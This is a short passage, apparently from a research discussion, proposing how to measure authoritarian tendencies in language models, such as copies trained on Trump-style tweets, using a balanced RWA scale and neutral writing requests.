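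Neither *AuAu* nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested a model before and after training on political text. The closest comparison is between Olmo's training stages, where the direction of the change differed between the questionnaire and the writing requests. The copies trained on Trump-style tweets would be good models to test first, because their higher PCT scores could come from conventionalism, submission, support for punishment or a tendency to agree with any statement. A balanced RWA scale measures the first three separately and reveals the fourth, and neutral writing requests would show whether any of these tendencies appear in the text that users ask for.
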